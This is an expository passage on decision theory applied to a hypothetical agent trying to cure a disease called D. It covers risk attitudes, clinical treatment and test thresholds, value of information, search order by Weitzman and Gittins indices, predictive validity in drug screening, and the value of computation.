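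The usual argument for accepting transitivity is that an agent without it can make a series of exchanges that leaves it worse off. Suppose an agent prefers P to Q, Q to R, and R to P, and would give up 100 cures each time to exchange a programme for one it prefers. If it starts with P, it exchanges P for R, R for Q, and Q for P. It now has the programme it started with but has given up 300 cures.

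Completeness is harder to defend. *Decision Theory* questions whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. The D agent avoids this problem because it counts only one thing. Continuity fails if some outcome is so bad that no gain could justify even the smallest chance of it. Much of the debate about risk concerns independence.

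### Can it be rational to avoid risk?

Many people would rather have $50 than a coin flip between nothing and $100. *Risk and Tradeoffs*, by the philosopher Lara Buchak, describes two people who make this choice for different reasons. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he doesn't want to risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory can represent this preference only by giving the second $50 less utility than the first, which describes Alice correctly but not Bob.

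The theory can't represent some common preferences. Buchak's main example comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who used sums of money, but we can ask the same questions about patients. Would you choose a plan that cures 50,000 people for certain, or one with an 89% chance of curing 50,000, a 10% chance of curing 100,000 and a 1% chance of curing no one? And would you choose an 11% chance of curing 50,000 people or a 10% chance of curing 100,000?

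In the version with money, most people take the certain prize in one choice and the larger prize in the other. No set of utilities is consistent with both choices. If curing no one has a utility of 0, preferring the certain cures means that 0.11 × u(50,000) is greater than 0.10 × u(100,000), while preferring the 10% chance of curing 100,000 means that the first is smaller.

Buchak argues that such preferences can be rational. Two agents may agree on the value and probability of every outcome, yet disagree about whether to take a sure gain or risk it for a larger one. Her *risk-weighted expected utility* starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent avoids risk and would value programme Q at only 25,000 cures.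 The table shows the Allais choices for an agent that values each cure equally.

| Plan | Expected cures | Value if r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 cures for certain | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 89% chance of 50,000, 10% of 100,000, 1% of none | 54,500 | 49,505 |
| 11% chance of 50,000, otherwise none | 5,500 | 605 |
| 10% chance of 100,000, otherwise none | 10,000 | 1,000 |

An agent that squares the probabilities makes the same choices as most people, while one that maximises expected cures takes the bold plan.

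Pettigrew (2020) replies in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. One way is to redescribe the outcomes, which the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) discusses. For example, curing no one after turning down 50,000 certain cures could count as worse than curing no one when nothing was certain. A person who would regret the choice may see it that way, but the D agent counts only patients cured, and that number is zero in both cases, so it has no reason to give them different utilities.

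Another reply does apply to the D agent. Suppose there is an 89% chance that D has a common form, in which case both the safe plan and the bold plan would cure 50,000 people. If D has the rare form, the safe plan still cures 50,000, while the bold plan has a 10 in 11 chance of curing everyone and otherwise cures no one. These are the same overall odds as in the table. A free test can show which form D has. If the test shows the rare form, the agent that squares probabilities values the bold plan at about 82,600 cures and chooses it. Taking the test therefore gives the same overall odds as choosing the bold plan now, which the agent values at 495 cures less than the safe plan. It would refuse the test, and would even give up 400 cures to avoid it.

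Briggs (2015) discusses this kind of case and Buchak's answers in a review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*. In the first answer, the agent foresees that it would change its mind after the test. Taking the test and then choosing the safe plan is therefore not an option, so it makes sense to avoid the test. In the second, the agent commits to the safe plan whatever it learns. Both answers may be consistent, but the agent must avoid evidence in the first and ignore it in the second. That is a serious drawback for an agent whose plan depends on experiments, so from here on the D agent will maximise expected cures.

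### When should a doctor treat without a diagnosis?

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat someone who may not have the disease. Suppose the cure for D now exists but has side effects, and a patient has symptoms that could be D or something harmless. If the patient has D, treatment brings a benefit B compared with leaving them untreated. If not, it does them harm H. When the probability of D is p, the expected gain from treating is:

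p × B − (1 − p) × H

Treatment is better than no treatment when this is positive, which means p is greater than H/(H + B). The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published this *treatment threshold* in 1975.

If H = 1 and B = 9, the threshold is 10%. Among 100 patients who each have a 10% chance of having D, treating everyone gives about 10 people a benefit of 9 and about 90 people a harm of 1, so the benefits and harms cancel out. A more dangerous drug would raise the threshold, and a deadlier disease would lower it.

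Doctors don't seem to follow this formula for tuberculosis. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five studies of how likely the disease must be before clinicians would treat it. In one, 28 health professionals in Rwanda gave an intuitive threshold of 52.5%, while a calculation from published risks gave 2.7%. In another, 242 professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh gave 25%, compared with a calculated 5.9%. The calculated threshold was also low when researchers used the clinicians' own estimates of the risks, so the clinicians seem to have known the risks roughly but combined them differently from the formula.

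A threshold of 50% implies that treating a healthy person is as bad as leaving a person with tuberculosis untreated. Clinicians may feel this way because they would regret a death they caused more than one they failed to prevent. In the Rwandan study, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the one the clinicians gave. Pressure on clinics may also raise clinicians' thresholds. An agent that counted only patients' lives would weigh a death from the drug the same as a death from the disease, so it would treat many people whom these clinicians would not.

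Some of the difference may come from the assumption that the doctor has to make a single, final decision. A South African study inferred thresholds from clinicians' decisions about hypothetical patients with HIV who might have tuberculosis. For hospital patients, the threshold was 3.4% if their condition was unstable and 79.6% if it was stable. A doctor can wait for more evidence when a patient is stable. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that withholding treatment does more harm when a patient is severely ill, and that the threshold changes as the patient gets better or worse.

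The formula can also mislead when the "disease" is an event that treatment is meant to prevent. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the example of a patient who has had a blood clot and may have another. A doctor who uses the risk of another clot both as the probability of disease and to calculate the benefit of treatment counts that risk twice. They suggest treating the predisposition to clots as certain and asking how high the risk of another clot must be to justify treatment. If a drug prevents 80% of clots but causes an equally serious bleed in 2% of patients, it is worth taking when the risk of a clot exceeds 2% ÷ 0.8, or 2.5%.

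### When is a test worth doing?

Now suppose there is a test for D. It is positive for 90% of people who have D (its *sensitivity*) and negative for 90% of people who don't (its *specificity*). With a treatment threshold of 10%, its usefulness depends on how likely D was beforehand:

| Probability of D before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
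| 1% | 8% | 0.1% | Neither test nor treat |
| 30% | 79% | 4.5% | Test, and treat if positive |
| 60% | 93% | 14% | Treat without testing |

If the probability of disease is 1% before the test, even a positive result leaves it below 10%, so the doctor wouldn't treat the patient either way. At 60%, even a negative result leaves it above 10%, so the doctor would treat either way. The test helps only in between, where the result determines the treatment. In a similar example from the National Academies, an abnormal exercise test would put the probability of disease at 98%, and a normal one would put it at 76%. Many physicians would think this difference too small to make the test worthwhile for diagnosis.

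Pauker and Kassirer worked out the limits of this middle range in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Below the treatment threshold, the doctor wouldn't treat without a test. Testing leads to treatment for some people who have D, each of whom gains B, and for some who don't, each of whom loses H. Above the threshold, the doctor would treat everyone without a test. Testing spares some healthy people the harm H but misses some sick people, who lose B. The test is worthwhile when the gains exceed the losses plus C, the cost and harm of the test itself. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, derive formulas equivalent to these, where Se is the sensitivity and Sp the specificity:

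Lower limit = [(1 − Sp) × H + C] / [(1 − Sp) × H + Se × B]

Upper limit = [Sp × H − C] / [Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B]

With H = 1, B = 9 and a free, harmless test, the doctor should test when the probability of D is between 1.2% and 50%. If the test's price and harm together equal a tenth of the harm of treating a healthy person (C = 0.1), the range narrows to between 2.4% and 44%. If they are too high, the test isn't worth doing at any probability.

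The test is most valuable at the treatment threshold, where the doctor has no reason to prefer treating or not treating. At 10%, it is worth 0.72 on the scale where H is 1. At 30%, it is worth half as much, because treating everyone is already a fairly good policy.

### How much is a trial worth?

The D agent can use the same method to decide whether to run a trial. Suppose treatment A cures 40% of patients. Treatment B cures either 80% or 10%, and the agent thinks these are equally likely. It can give each patient only one treatment. If the agent has to choose now, B is slightly better, because its expected cure rate is 45%.

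If the agent could first learn B's true cure rate, it would use B if the rate was 80% and A if it was 10%. It would then cure an average of (80% + 40%)/2, or 60%, compared with 45% if it chose B without knowing the rate. The difference of 15 percentage points is the *value of information*, which is how much better the agent expects to do by learning something before it chooses. With 100,000 patients, the trial is worth up to 15,000 cures.

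The agent has to account for patients who die during the trial. If 10,000 die, it can expect to cure 60% of the remaining 90,000, or 54,000 people, which is more than the 45,000 it would cure by choosing now. If 30,000 die, it can expect to cure only 42,000, so it should give everyone B immediately. The trial is worth running if fewer than 25,000 patients would die waiting for the result.

A real trial can also give the wrong answer. If it has an 80% chance of identifying B's true rate correctly, whichever rate that is, the agent will sometimes use B when it should use A, or A when it should use B. The expected cure rate is 53%, so the trial is worth 8,000 cures, not counting the effect of any delay. If the trial is right only 60% of the time, it is worth 1,000. At 55%, it is worth nothing, because B would look slightly better than A even after a bad result.

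Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't make a trial worthwhile. If B cured either 80% or 45% of patients, the agent would be very unsure how good B was, but it would use B in both cases. Learning the true rate might help it plan how many hospital beds are needed, but wouldn't change its choice of treatment. If an agent maximises expected utility, free information can never lower that expected utility, because the agent can always ignore the information.

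### When is a plan good enough?

Maximising expected utility means finding the best plan available, but comparing every possible plan for curing D would take far too long. Herbert Simon, who co-wrote GPS, argued in the 1950s that people and organisations usually do what he called *satisficing* instead. They decide what would be good enough, look at options one at a time, and take the first that meets the standard. He and the political scientist James March compared this to looking in a haystack for a needle sharp enough to sew with, instead of the sharpest needle there.

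Satisficing, or taking the first plan that is good enough, can be the best policy once we count the patients who die while the agent thinks. Suppose each new plan is equally likely to cure any number of people from 0 to 100,000, and that the delay from working it out means 500 fewer cures. If the agent has a plan that would cure 90,000 people, a new one has a 10% chance of being better, and if it is better, it cures 5,000 more on average. Looking for it therefore gains 500 cures on average, exactly as many as the delay loses. The agent should take the first plan that would cure at least 90,000 people, which it will find after considering ten plans on average. If each delay loses 2,000 cures, it should take the first plan that would cure at least 80,000, which it will find after five on average.

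To calculate these standards, the agent has to know how good the plans it hasn't considered are likely to be. Simon's satisficer can do without this knowledge because it starts with a rough standard, then raises it if good plans are easy to find and lowers it if they aren't. If it sets the standard too low and never raises it, it may accept a plan that cures 50,000 people when a little more thought would have produced one that cures 80,000.

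Stopping the search at a good enough plan is different from having a goal that is itself limited. Suppose an agent wants to cure at least 50,000 people and cares only whether it reaches that number. In the previous example, treatment A can't reach it and treatment B has a 50% chance, with or without a trial. Learning B's true cure rate is therefore worth nothing to this agent, however carefully it searches for plans. If it found out that B cured only 10% of patients, it would have no reason to switch to A, although switching would cure another 30,000 people.

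## How does it divide effort among candidates, tests and better tools?

When untried plans all look alike, an agent only has to decide when to stop looking. Usually it knows something about each plan, so it also has to decide which to try first. For example, the D agent may think that a gene therapy will probably fail but would cure everyone if it worked, while a drug is more likely to work but would cure fewer people.

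### Which approach should go first?

Suppose approach A, a drug, has a 50% chance of curing 50,000 patients, and approach B, a gene therapy, has a 20% chance of curing all 100,000. Trying either one takes time and money that the agent could have used to save patients in other ways. In units of 500 cures, A yields 100 if it works and B yields 200. Trying A means giving up 20 units elsewhere, and trying B means giving up 10. Each is worth 30 on its own, because 0.5 × 100 − 20 and 0.2 × 200 − 10 are both 30.

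If the agent can try both, it should start with B. This costs 10 and has a 20% chance of curing everyone, in which case the agent stops. Otherwise it tries A, which is worth 30:

−10 + 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 30 = 54

Starting with A costs 20. Half the time A fails, and the agent goes on to B, which is worth 30. If A succeeds, the agent has 100 in hand, but B is still worth trying, because for a cost of 10 it has a 20% chance of adding another 100. Trying it raises the expected total from 100 to 110:

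−20 + 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 30 = 50

In either order, the agent ends up with B if B works and A if only A does. But it spends 4 less on average if it starts with B, because it can then skip A one time in five, whereas if it starts with A it always has to try both.

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, gives a rule that finds the best order for any number of approaches. Suppose the agent already has a result worth z and is considering one more approach, which costs c and yields V with probability p. Trying it gains V − z if it succeeds, so it is worthwhile when p × (V − z) is greater than c. Rearranging this gives:

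z < V − c/p

The right-hand side is the approach's *index*, which is how good the agent's best result must already be for the approach to stop being worth trying. A's index is 100 − 20/0.5, or 60, and B's is 200 − 10/0.2, or 150. The agent should always try the approach with the highest index next, and stop once its best result so far exceeds the index of every untried approach.

Weitzman proved that no other policy does better on average. Each approach's index depends only on that approach, so an agent with twenty approaches can do twenty short calculations instead of comparing more than two quintillion orders.

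We can also calculate the best policy's value quickly by ignoring the costs and counting each success as worth no more than the approach's index. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) credits this method to the computer scientist Robert Kleinberg and colleagues. Under this method, B yields 150 with a probability of 0.2. If B fails, A yields 60 half the time. The total is again 0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 60 = 54.

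### Why long shots often go first

It is sometimes better to start with an approach that is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a company is looking for a cheaper way to make a product. The alpha technology would save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. It costs 15 to research and takes one period. Omega has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. It costs 20 and takes two periods. With interest at 10% per period, alpha is worth 55.5 by itself and omega 19.7. Alpha is also cheaper, faster and safer. Yet the company does slightly better by starting with omega, which gives an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

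The agent tries an approach now instead of later because the approach might succeed well enough to end the search. How badly it might fail doesn't affect its place in the order, because the agent can fall back on something else. An approach with a small chance of a large success can therefore come before one that is better on average.

If every approach would cure the same number of people, V is the same for all of them, and the agent should start with the one that has the highest ratio of success probability to cost. It should try an approach with a 10% chance of success and a cost of 2 before one with a 30% chance and a cost of 10.

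### Where the rule fails

Weitzman's rule assumes that the approaches are independent and that the agent tries them one at a time and uses only the best result. It also assumes that the agent knows the odds and costs in advance and can return to an earlier result. Weitzman acknowledged that many of his assumptions were unrealistic.

Assuming independence is a particular problem for D. Suppose the agent has another gene therapy, C, with the same cost, value and 20% chance of success as B. Both block the same protein, and there is a 25% chance that this protein causes D. If it does, each therapy has an 80% chance of working, and if it doesn't, neither can work. When B fails, the protein probably doesn't cause D. The chance that C will work falls from 20% to 5%, and its index falls from 150 to 0. The agent should now try A, although C originally ranked ahead of it.

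No simple index handles every kind of connection between approaches. Beyhaghi and Cai report that when rewards can depend on each other in any way, no efficient method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of what the best predetermined order would achieve. That is a worst case. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, found that index policies remain optimal for a large class of ways of learning during the search.

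Trying one approach at a time may also be too slow when patients are dying. If the agent tries A and B together, it always spends effort on both, so the expected total falls from 54 to 50. But if B fails, which happens 80% of the time, A is already under way. Running both at once is therefore better if waiting for B's result before starting A would lose more than 5 units, or 2,500 cures.

The agent might also be able to use both results. If A and B cured entirely different patients, each would be worth trying whether or not the other worked, and the agent wouldn't save anything by starting with B.

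In Weitzman's model, the agent pays the whole cost of an approach before it learns anything. Real research proceeds in stages, and a laboratory can give up on an approach after a bad result in mice. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a version of the rule still works in this case. The agent recalculates the index of an approach after each stage and always continues with the approach that has the highest index. A good result in mice can therefore move an approach to the front, and a poor one can move it behind approaches that the agent hasn't started.

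### Learning while treating patients

An agent often can't tell how well a treatment works by trying it once, because one patient's recovery might be luck. It has to keep treating people while it learns which treatment is better. Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler choosing among several slot machines who can learn how well each one pays only by playing it.

In 1933, William Thompson proposed a method now known as *Thompson sampling*, which gives each patient a treatment with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the best one. In the earlier example, a standard treatment cures 40% of patients and a new one cures either 80% or 10%, with equal probability, so the first patient has a 50% chance of getting the new treatment. If they get it and recover, the probability that the new treatment is the better one rises to 89%, so the next patient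 has an 89% chance of getting it. If they get it and don't recover, both probabilities fall to 18%.

With this method, the agent quickly moves patients away from a bad treatment but rarely abandons a good one because of a little bad luck. But the calculation doesn't account for how many patients are still to come. It produces the same result for ten more patients as for ten thousand, even though information is worth much more when there are ten thousand left to treat.

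The statistician John Gittins found a way to take future patients into account. Suppose a new treatment has a 20% chance of curing everyone and otherwise cures no one, and treating one patient is enough to find out which. Suppose each patient also counts 90% as much as the one before, perhaps because there is a 10% chance before each new patient that a better treatment will arrive and make the comparison irrelevant. How good would an existing treatment have to be for the agent to skip the new one?

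Let g be the existing treatment's cure rate. If the agent tries the new treatment, there is a 20% chance that it can cure everyone from then on. There is an 80% chance that the first patient isn't cured and the agent goes back to the existing treatment, with 90% of its original value left. The two options are equally good when:

g = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × g

This gives g = 0.71, the new treatment's *Gittins index*. Because 0.71 is higher than 0.7, the agent should try the new treatment, which probably doesn't work, before one that cures 70% of patients. If each patient counted only half as much as the one before, the index would be 0.33. If later patients didn't count at all, it would be 0.2, the chance of curing the first patient.

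Beyhaghi and Cai point out that Weitzman's index is a special case of Gittins's. Both measure how good a guaranteed alternative must be for the agent to be indifferent between it and the uncertain option. Always choosing the treatment with the highest Gittins index is the best policy if the treatments are independent and each patient counts for a fixed percentage less than the one before. With a fixed number of patients, as with D, this rule only approximates the best policy, but the case is simple enough that we can count the cures directly.

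With 100 patients, the existing treatment would cure 70 on average. Trying the new treatment on the first patient raises this to about 75. That patient's chance of a cure falls from 70% to 20%, but everyone else's rises to 76%. The experiment increases the expected number of cures if there are at least ten patients.

A patient who didn't know their place in the queue would prefer the policy with the experiment, but one who knew they were first would refuse, and a doctor who put that patient's interests first would agree. An agent that counts only cures would run the experiment anyway unless a constraint, such as a consent rule, stopped it. The conflict is much weaker when the new treatment looks about as good as the old one, because the first patient then gives up little or nothing by taking part.

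It may also take years to find out whether a patient with D is cured. Most patients would need treatment before the first results arrived, so the agent couldn't adjust its choice after each patient. It would learn more by treating a group of patients in a trial and using the result for the rest.

### How tests improve the odds

Chemists can supply thousands of compounds, nearly all of them useless, and the agent can't try most of them in patients. It relies on cheaper tests in cells and animals to choose which ones to try. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, modeled this process mathematically to investigate why drug research became so much less efficient between 1950 and 2010.

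Their model starts with the odds that a candidate is good, meaning that it would succeed if the agent developed it fully. Each stage of testing has a *true-positive rate*, which is another name for its sensitivity, and a *false-positive rate*, the fraction of bad candidates that it passes. The odds after the stage are:

odds before × true-positive rate / false-positive rate

Suppose the agent has 80 good compounds among 800,000 bad ones, and that every stage passes 50% of the good and 5% of the bad. Each stage then multiplies the odds by ten:

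| Stage | Good compounds left | Bad compounds left | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 800,000 | 1 to 10,000 |
| After tests in cells | 40 | 40,000 | 1 to 1,000 |
| After tests in mice | 20 | 2,000 | 1 to 100 |
| After small trials | 10 | 100 | 1 to 10 |

Because the ratios multiply, doubling the ratio at any stage doubles the final odds. A stage that passes good and bad compounds at the same rate doesn't improve the odds, however many compounds it rejects.

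A stage can improve the odds and still discard most of the good compounds. A stage that passed 10% of the good compounds and 1% of the bad would also multiply the odds by ten, but after three such stages the agent could expect to have less than a tenth of one good compound left. It would probably have thrown away every cure it started with.

### Why a small gain in validity matters so much

A test's *predictive validity* is how closely its ranking of candidates matches their ranking in patients. Scannell and Bosley measure this as a correlation, where 1 means the test score perfectly predicts how well a compound works in patients and 0 means it has no predictive value. They found that raising the correlation by 0.1 can do as much good as testing ten, and sometimes a hundred, times as many candidates.

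To see why, imagine a graph where each point is a compound, placed from left to right by its test score and from bottom to top by how well it would work in patients. Scannell and Bosley assume that both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The points form a round cloud if the test has low validity and a narrow, upward-sloping band if it has high validity. The agent draws a vertical line at its pass mark and keeps the compounds to the right. The good compounds are those above a horizontal line near the top of the graph. When the cloud is round, few of the points to the right of the pass mark are also above that line.

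We can measure both scores in standard deviations above the average. If a compound has a test score of s and the correlation is ρ, its expected score in patients is ρ × s. The actual score varies around this with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). If one compound in 1,000 is good, a good compound scores at least 3.09 in patients.

Screening more compounds lets the agent raise its pass mark and keep only the very best. The table shows the chance that a compound exactly at the pass mark is good:

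| Predictive validity | Keep the top 1 in 1,000 | Keep the top 1 in 10,000 | Keep the top 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.4 | 2.2% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| 0.5 | 3.7% | 7.8% | 13% |
| 0.6 | 6.1% | 14% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 72% | 96% |

If a test has a validity of 0.4 and an agent keeps the top 1 in 10,000 compounds, the pass mark is 3.72 standard deviations above the mean. Testing ten times as many compounds would let the agent raise the pass mark to 4.26. On average, 40% of that increase carries over to patients, so the expected score in patients rises by 0.22. Raising the validity to 0.5 instead adds 0.1 × 3.72, or 0.37. Each tenfold increase in testing raises the pass mark by only about half a standard deviation, while an improvement in validity applies to the whole score. Higher validity also makes compounds with the same test score vary less in patients, though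 that effect is small in this example.

Scannell, Bosley and colleagues give a similar example in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (2022), but they average over all the compounds that pass the test, not just those at the threshold. Raising the test's validity from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the proportion of good compounds among them from 5% to 10%. To get the same improvement with the old test, the agent would have to screen about 40 times as many compounds.

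The hundredfold case occurs when the test is poor and the agent is already screening a great many compounds. At a validity of 0.2, keeping the top 1 in 10 million compounds instead of the top 1 in 100,000 raises the chance at the pass mark from 1.1% to 1.8%. Keeping the top 1 in 100,000 but improving the validity to 0.3 raises it to 2.9%. More screening helps much more when the test is good. At a validity of 0.9, keeping the top 1 in 10,000 instead of the top 1 in 1,000 raises the chance from 24% to 72%.

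Adding more tests doesn't fully make up for low validity either. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, finding one good candidate took 14 candidates with a single test of validity 0.9, but 70 with three tests in a row of validity 0.6. A second test can even make the result worse if it mostly agrees with the first but has little relation to patients. Two experiments in mice might agree because both depend on some feature of mice that people don't share.

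### Should the D agent improve its tests first?

Suppose the D agent can afford to take ten compounds into trials. If each has a 5% chance of being good, there is a 40% chance that at least one is. If each has a 10% chance, this rises to 65%. (This assumes that the compounds succeed or fail independently. If they all block the same protein, they will tend to fail together.)

If the agent starts the trials now, a successful drug would cure 60,000 people. It could instead spend a year developing cells that behave more like those of patients with D, but by then only 55,000 people would be alive to benefit. Starting now would cure about 24,000 people on average. If the better cells doubled each compound's chance of success from 5% to 10%, waiting would cure about 36,000 on average. If the project failed, the agent could still run the original trials a year late, so the project is worthwhile if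 it has at least a 15% chance of success.

An agent might easily overlook this plan if it measured progress by how many compounds it had tested, because that number wouldn't change for a year. Scannell and Bosley think drug companies made a similar mistake. Managers can easily measure how many compounds a laboratory screens and what each one costs, but they can only guess at the validity of a new test.

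Improving the test isn't always the best use of effort. If the agent already has a good test but only a few hundred compounds, it should probably get more compounds. If nobody has any idea how to make a better test, a year spent looking for one may achieve nothing. Sometimes the best choice is to spend less on a poor test. Scannell and colleagues suggest that some cancer drug developers could have started early trials after less animal testing, since they often learned little from the animal results.

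### Does the history of drug discovery fit the model?

Between 1950 and 2010, the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold. Over the same period, many research tools became much more powerful. In the 1980s and 1990s alone, the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. Scannell and Bosley suggest that the validity of the available tests fell enough to cancel out these gains. Good tests led to good drugs, and once doctors could treat a disease well, companies had less reason to keep using the test. The diseases that still lacked good treatments were those with poor tests. Good models of stomach acid, for instance, led to effective ulcer drugs, which made the models commercially redundant.

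In the 1930s, Gerhard Domagk discovered the first sulfa drug after testing probably no more than a few hundred dyes, partly in infected mice. The compound that led to it had no effect on bacteria in a dish, because it becomes active only inside the body. By the late 1990s, companies searching for antibiotics were testing large collections of compounds against isolated bacterial proteins. GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 such screens, each with up to 500,000 compounds, and found no broad-spectrum drug worth testing in patients. Many compounds that worked on the isolated protein probably couldn't get into a living bacterium or stay there.

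In the model, the best of 200 compounds from a test with a validity of 0.8 is more likely to work than the best of 10 million from a test with a validity of 0.2. But nobody measured the validity of either method, so validity is only a possible explanation for the difference. The later companies were also looking for drugs that worked against many kinds of bacteria, which may be harder to find, and their collections contained few compounds suited to the task. Scannell and colleagues discuss these two factors but doubt that they fully explain the difference.

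Hepatitis C provides better evidence, because a new test came before the new drugs. The virus was so hard to grow in cells that researchers had no practical way to search for drugs against it. In 1999, researchers created *replicons*, shortened versions of the virus's genetic material that copy themselves reliably in cells. Drug companies used replicons to discover most of the first generation of drugs that act directly on the virus, and to develop all of them. Replicons were useful even though they lack some parts of the real virus, so a test doesn't have to reproduce every detail of a disease. But going from almost no usable test to a good one is a much bigger change than 0.1, so it doesn't tell us much about the value of small improvements.

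Research on stroke shows how a test can mislead even when scientists understand the cause of a disease. A 2007 review that Scannell and colleagues quote counted at least 883 drugs that had shown some benefit in animals. Researchers had tested 97 of these in people and found clear evidence that two worked. Animals typically got tirilazad, one of the drugs that failed, ten minutes after the stroke, while patients got it five hours after. The animal experiments may have correctly shown what the drug does when given within ten minutes, but hardly any patient could have received it that quickly.

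### How much can an agent rely on the model?

The model is meant for early research, where no more than about one candidate in ten is good. Its results also depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distributions, since the best of 10 million compounds lies far out in the tail of the bell curve. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions and often, but not always, got similar results.

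Nobody can measure predictive validity directly. Researchers would have to test a representative sample of compounds in patients, including those that did badly in the laboratory, which would be neither ethical nor affordable. In practice, they see patient results only for compounds that passed the laboratory tests. Even with a representative sample, they might need hundreds of compounds to distinguish confidently between a validity of 0.5 and one of 0.7. An agent that planned to raise validity by 0.1 might therefore never find out whether it had succeeded.

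For some diseases, researchers can check a test against drugs whose effects in patients they already know. The D agent has only one such drug, the one that slows the disease. It could check whether its cells and mice respond to this drug but not to drugs that have already failed in patients. Scannell and colleagues also recommend asking how closely a test matches the biology of the disease and whether it measures the same outcome as a trial would. Answering these questions for Alzheimer's disease would take an expert several weeks, plus a week or two for each kind of mouse or rat, which is much less work than a failed trial.

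Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, found that the value of a 0.1 improvement in a trial's validity depends on the starting point. In their example, raising validity from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the chance that a drug that passes will be profitable by 18% of its previous value. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increased that chance by only 1.5%. In the earlier table, gains in validity matter more when validity is already high. The pattern is different here because 39% of drugs pass the trial, while only about 2% are good enough to be profitable. Even with perfect validity, about 94% of the drugs that passed would not be good enough. To benefit from a very accurate test, the agent also has to set a high pass mark.

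Scannell and Singh (2025), in *The predictive validity crisis*, warned that some companies use AI to run poor tests faster, and so produce false positives faster. They name no companies and give no failure rates. A faster test with the same pass mark would also find more good compounds, though they would make up the same share of the compounds that pass. This would help an agent that could afford to try every passing compound in patients, but trials cost so much more than screening that the agent usually can't.

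Scannell co-wrote all four of these works, and his consultancy advises drug and finance companies, including some that sell disease models. Human genetics gives the argument some independent support, since projects are about twice as likely to succeed if genetic evidence from people already suggests that the drug's target affects the disease. This fits the idea that evidence from people better predicts results in people, although companies may also choose such projects for diseases that are easier to treat.

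Mellnik and Scannell argue that companies have little incentive to invest in better tests, despite their value, because a company can patent a new compound, while much of the benefit of a better test goes to its competitors. The D agent's goal is for patients to be cured, so it values a test just as much if another laboratory uses it to find the drug first.

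## How much of the search for a cure can thinking replace?

Ranking approaches, improving tests and designing trials all take thought, and patients with D die while the agent thinks. But if it thinks too little, it runs the wrong experiments, and more patients die as a result. The agent therefore has to treat thinking as one of its actions and weigh the benefit of more thinking against the delay. Good thinking can make some, but not all, laboratory work and trials unnecessary.

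### When should the agent stop thinking and act?

In the early 1990s, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed that an agent should estimate the *value of computation* (VOC). As *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines it, this is the improvement the agent can expect in its decision from a piece of thinking, and from any further thinking that follows, minus the cost of all that thinking:

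VOC = expected improvement in the decision − cost of the thinking

The agent should keep thinking while some piece of thinking has a positive value, then take the action that looks best. This value is similar to the value of information, except that the agent learns from its own reasoning. A chess player who looks three moves further ahead gets no new facts about the board but may still find a better move.

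Suppose the D agent is choosing its next experiment. It expects an experiment on patients' cells to lead to 20,000 cures and one in mice to lead to 18,000. It could first spend a month reanalysing old data, which would either raise its estimate for the mice to 28,000 or lower it to 8,000, with equal probability. It would then choose the mice if the estimate rose and the cells if it fell, for an average of 24,000 cures, which is 4,000 more than if it chose the cells now. If the delay would mean 400 fewer cures, the value of computation is 3,600 cures, so the agent should do the analysis.

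Now suppose that a second month of thinking could change either estimate by at most 1,000. The agent would choose the same experiment whatever it found, so it should start that experiment now rather than lose 400 cures by waiting.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) points out that an agent that considers only one piece of thinking at a time often stops too early, because it can take several pieces to change its mind. Suppose each week of analysis means 100 fewer cures and moves the estimate for the mice up or down by 1,500. One week can raise the estimate only to 19,500, which is still below 20,000, so a single week looks worthless. But two weeks have a one in four chance of raising it to 21,000, for an average gain of 250 cures. The agent would do the second week only if the first went well, so the average loss is 150 cures, which is less than the gain and makes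 the analysis worth starting.

Hay and colleagues also proved a limit on how long an agent should think. Under the best policy, the average number of thinking steps is at most the value of knowing everything relevant divided by the value lost with each step. If complete knowledge would be worth 4,000 cures and each month of thinking loses 400, the agent should think for at most ten months on average.

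The agent may think for much longer in a particular case. Suppose an existing treatment cures half of patients, and the agent runs simulations to find out whether a new one cures a third or two thirds. If the simulations produce equal numbers of successes and failures, the agent knows no more than it did at the start, so another simulation is worth as much as the first. With bad luck, it can use more computation on the decision than the decision was worth, without making a mistake at any step.

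### Why can't it choose the perfect amount of thinking?

Deciding whether to think for another month also takes thought. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover planning its next move as a sandstorm approaches. More planning leads to a better move, but the storm may damage the rover while it plans. They show that working out the ideal amount of planning takes noticeably longer than the planning itself. The rover then has to decide how to divide its time between the two, which also takes time, and so on without end.

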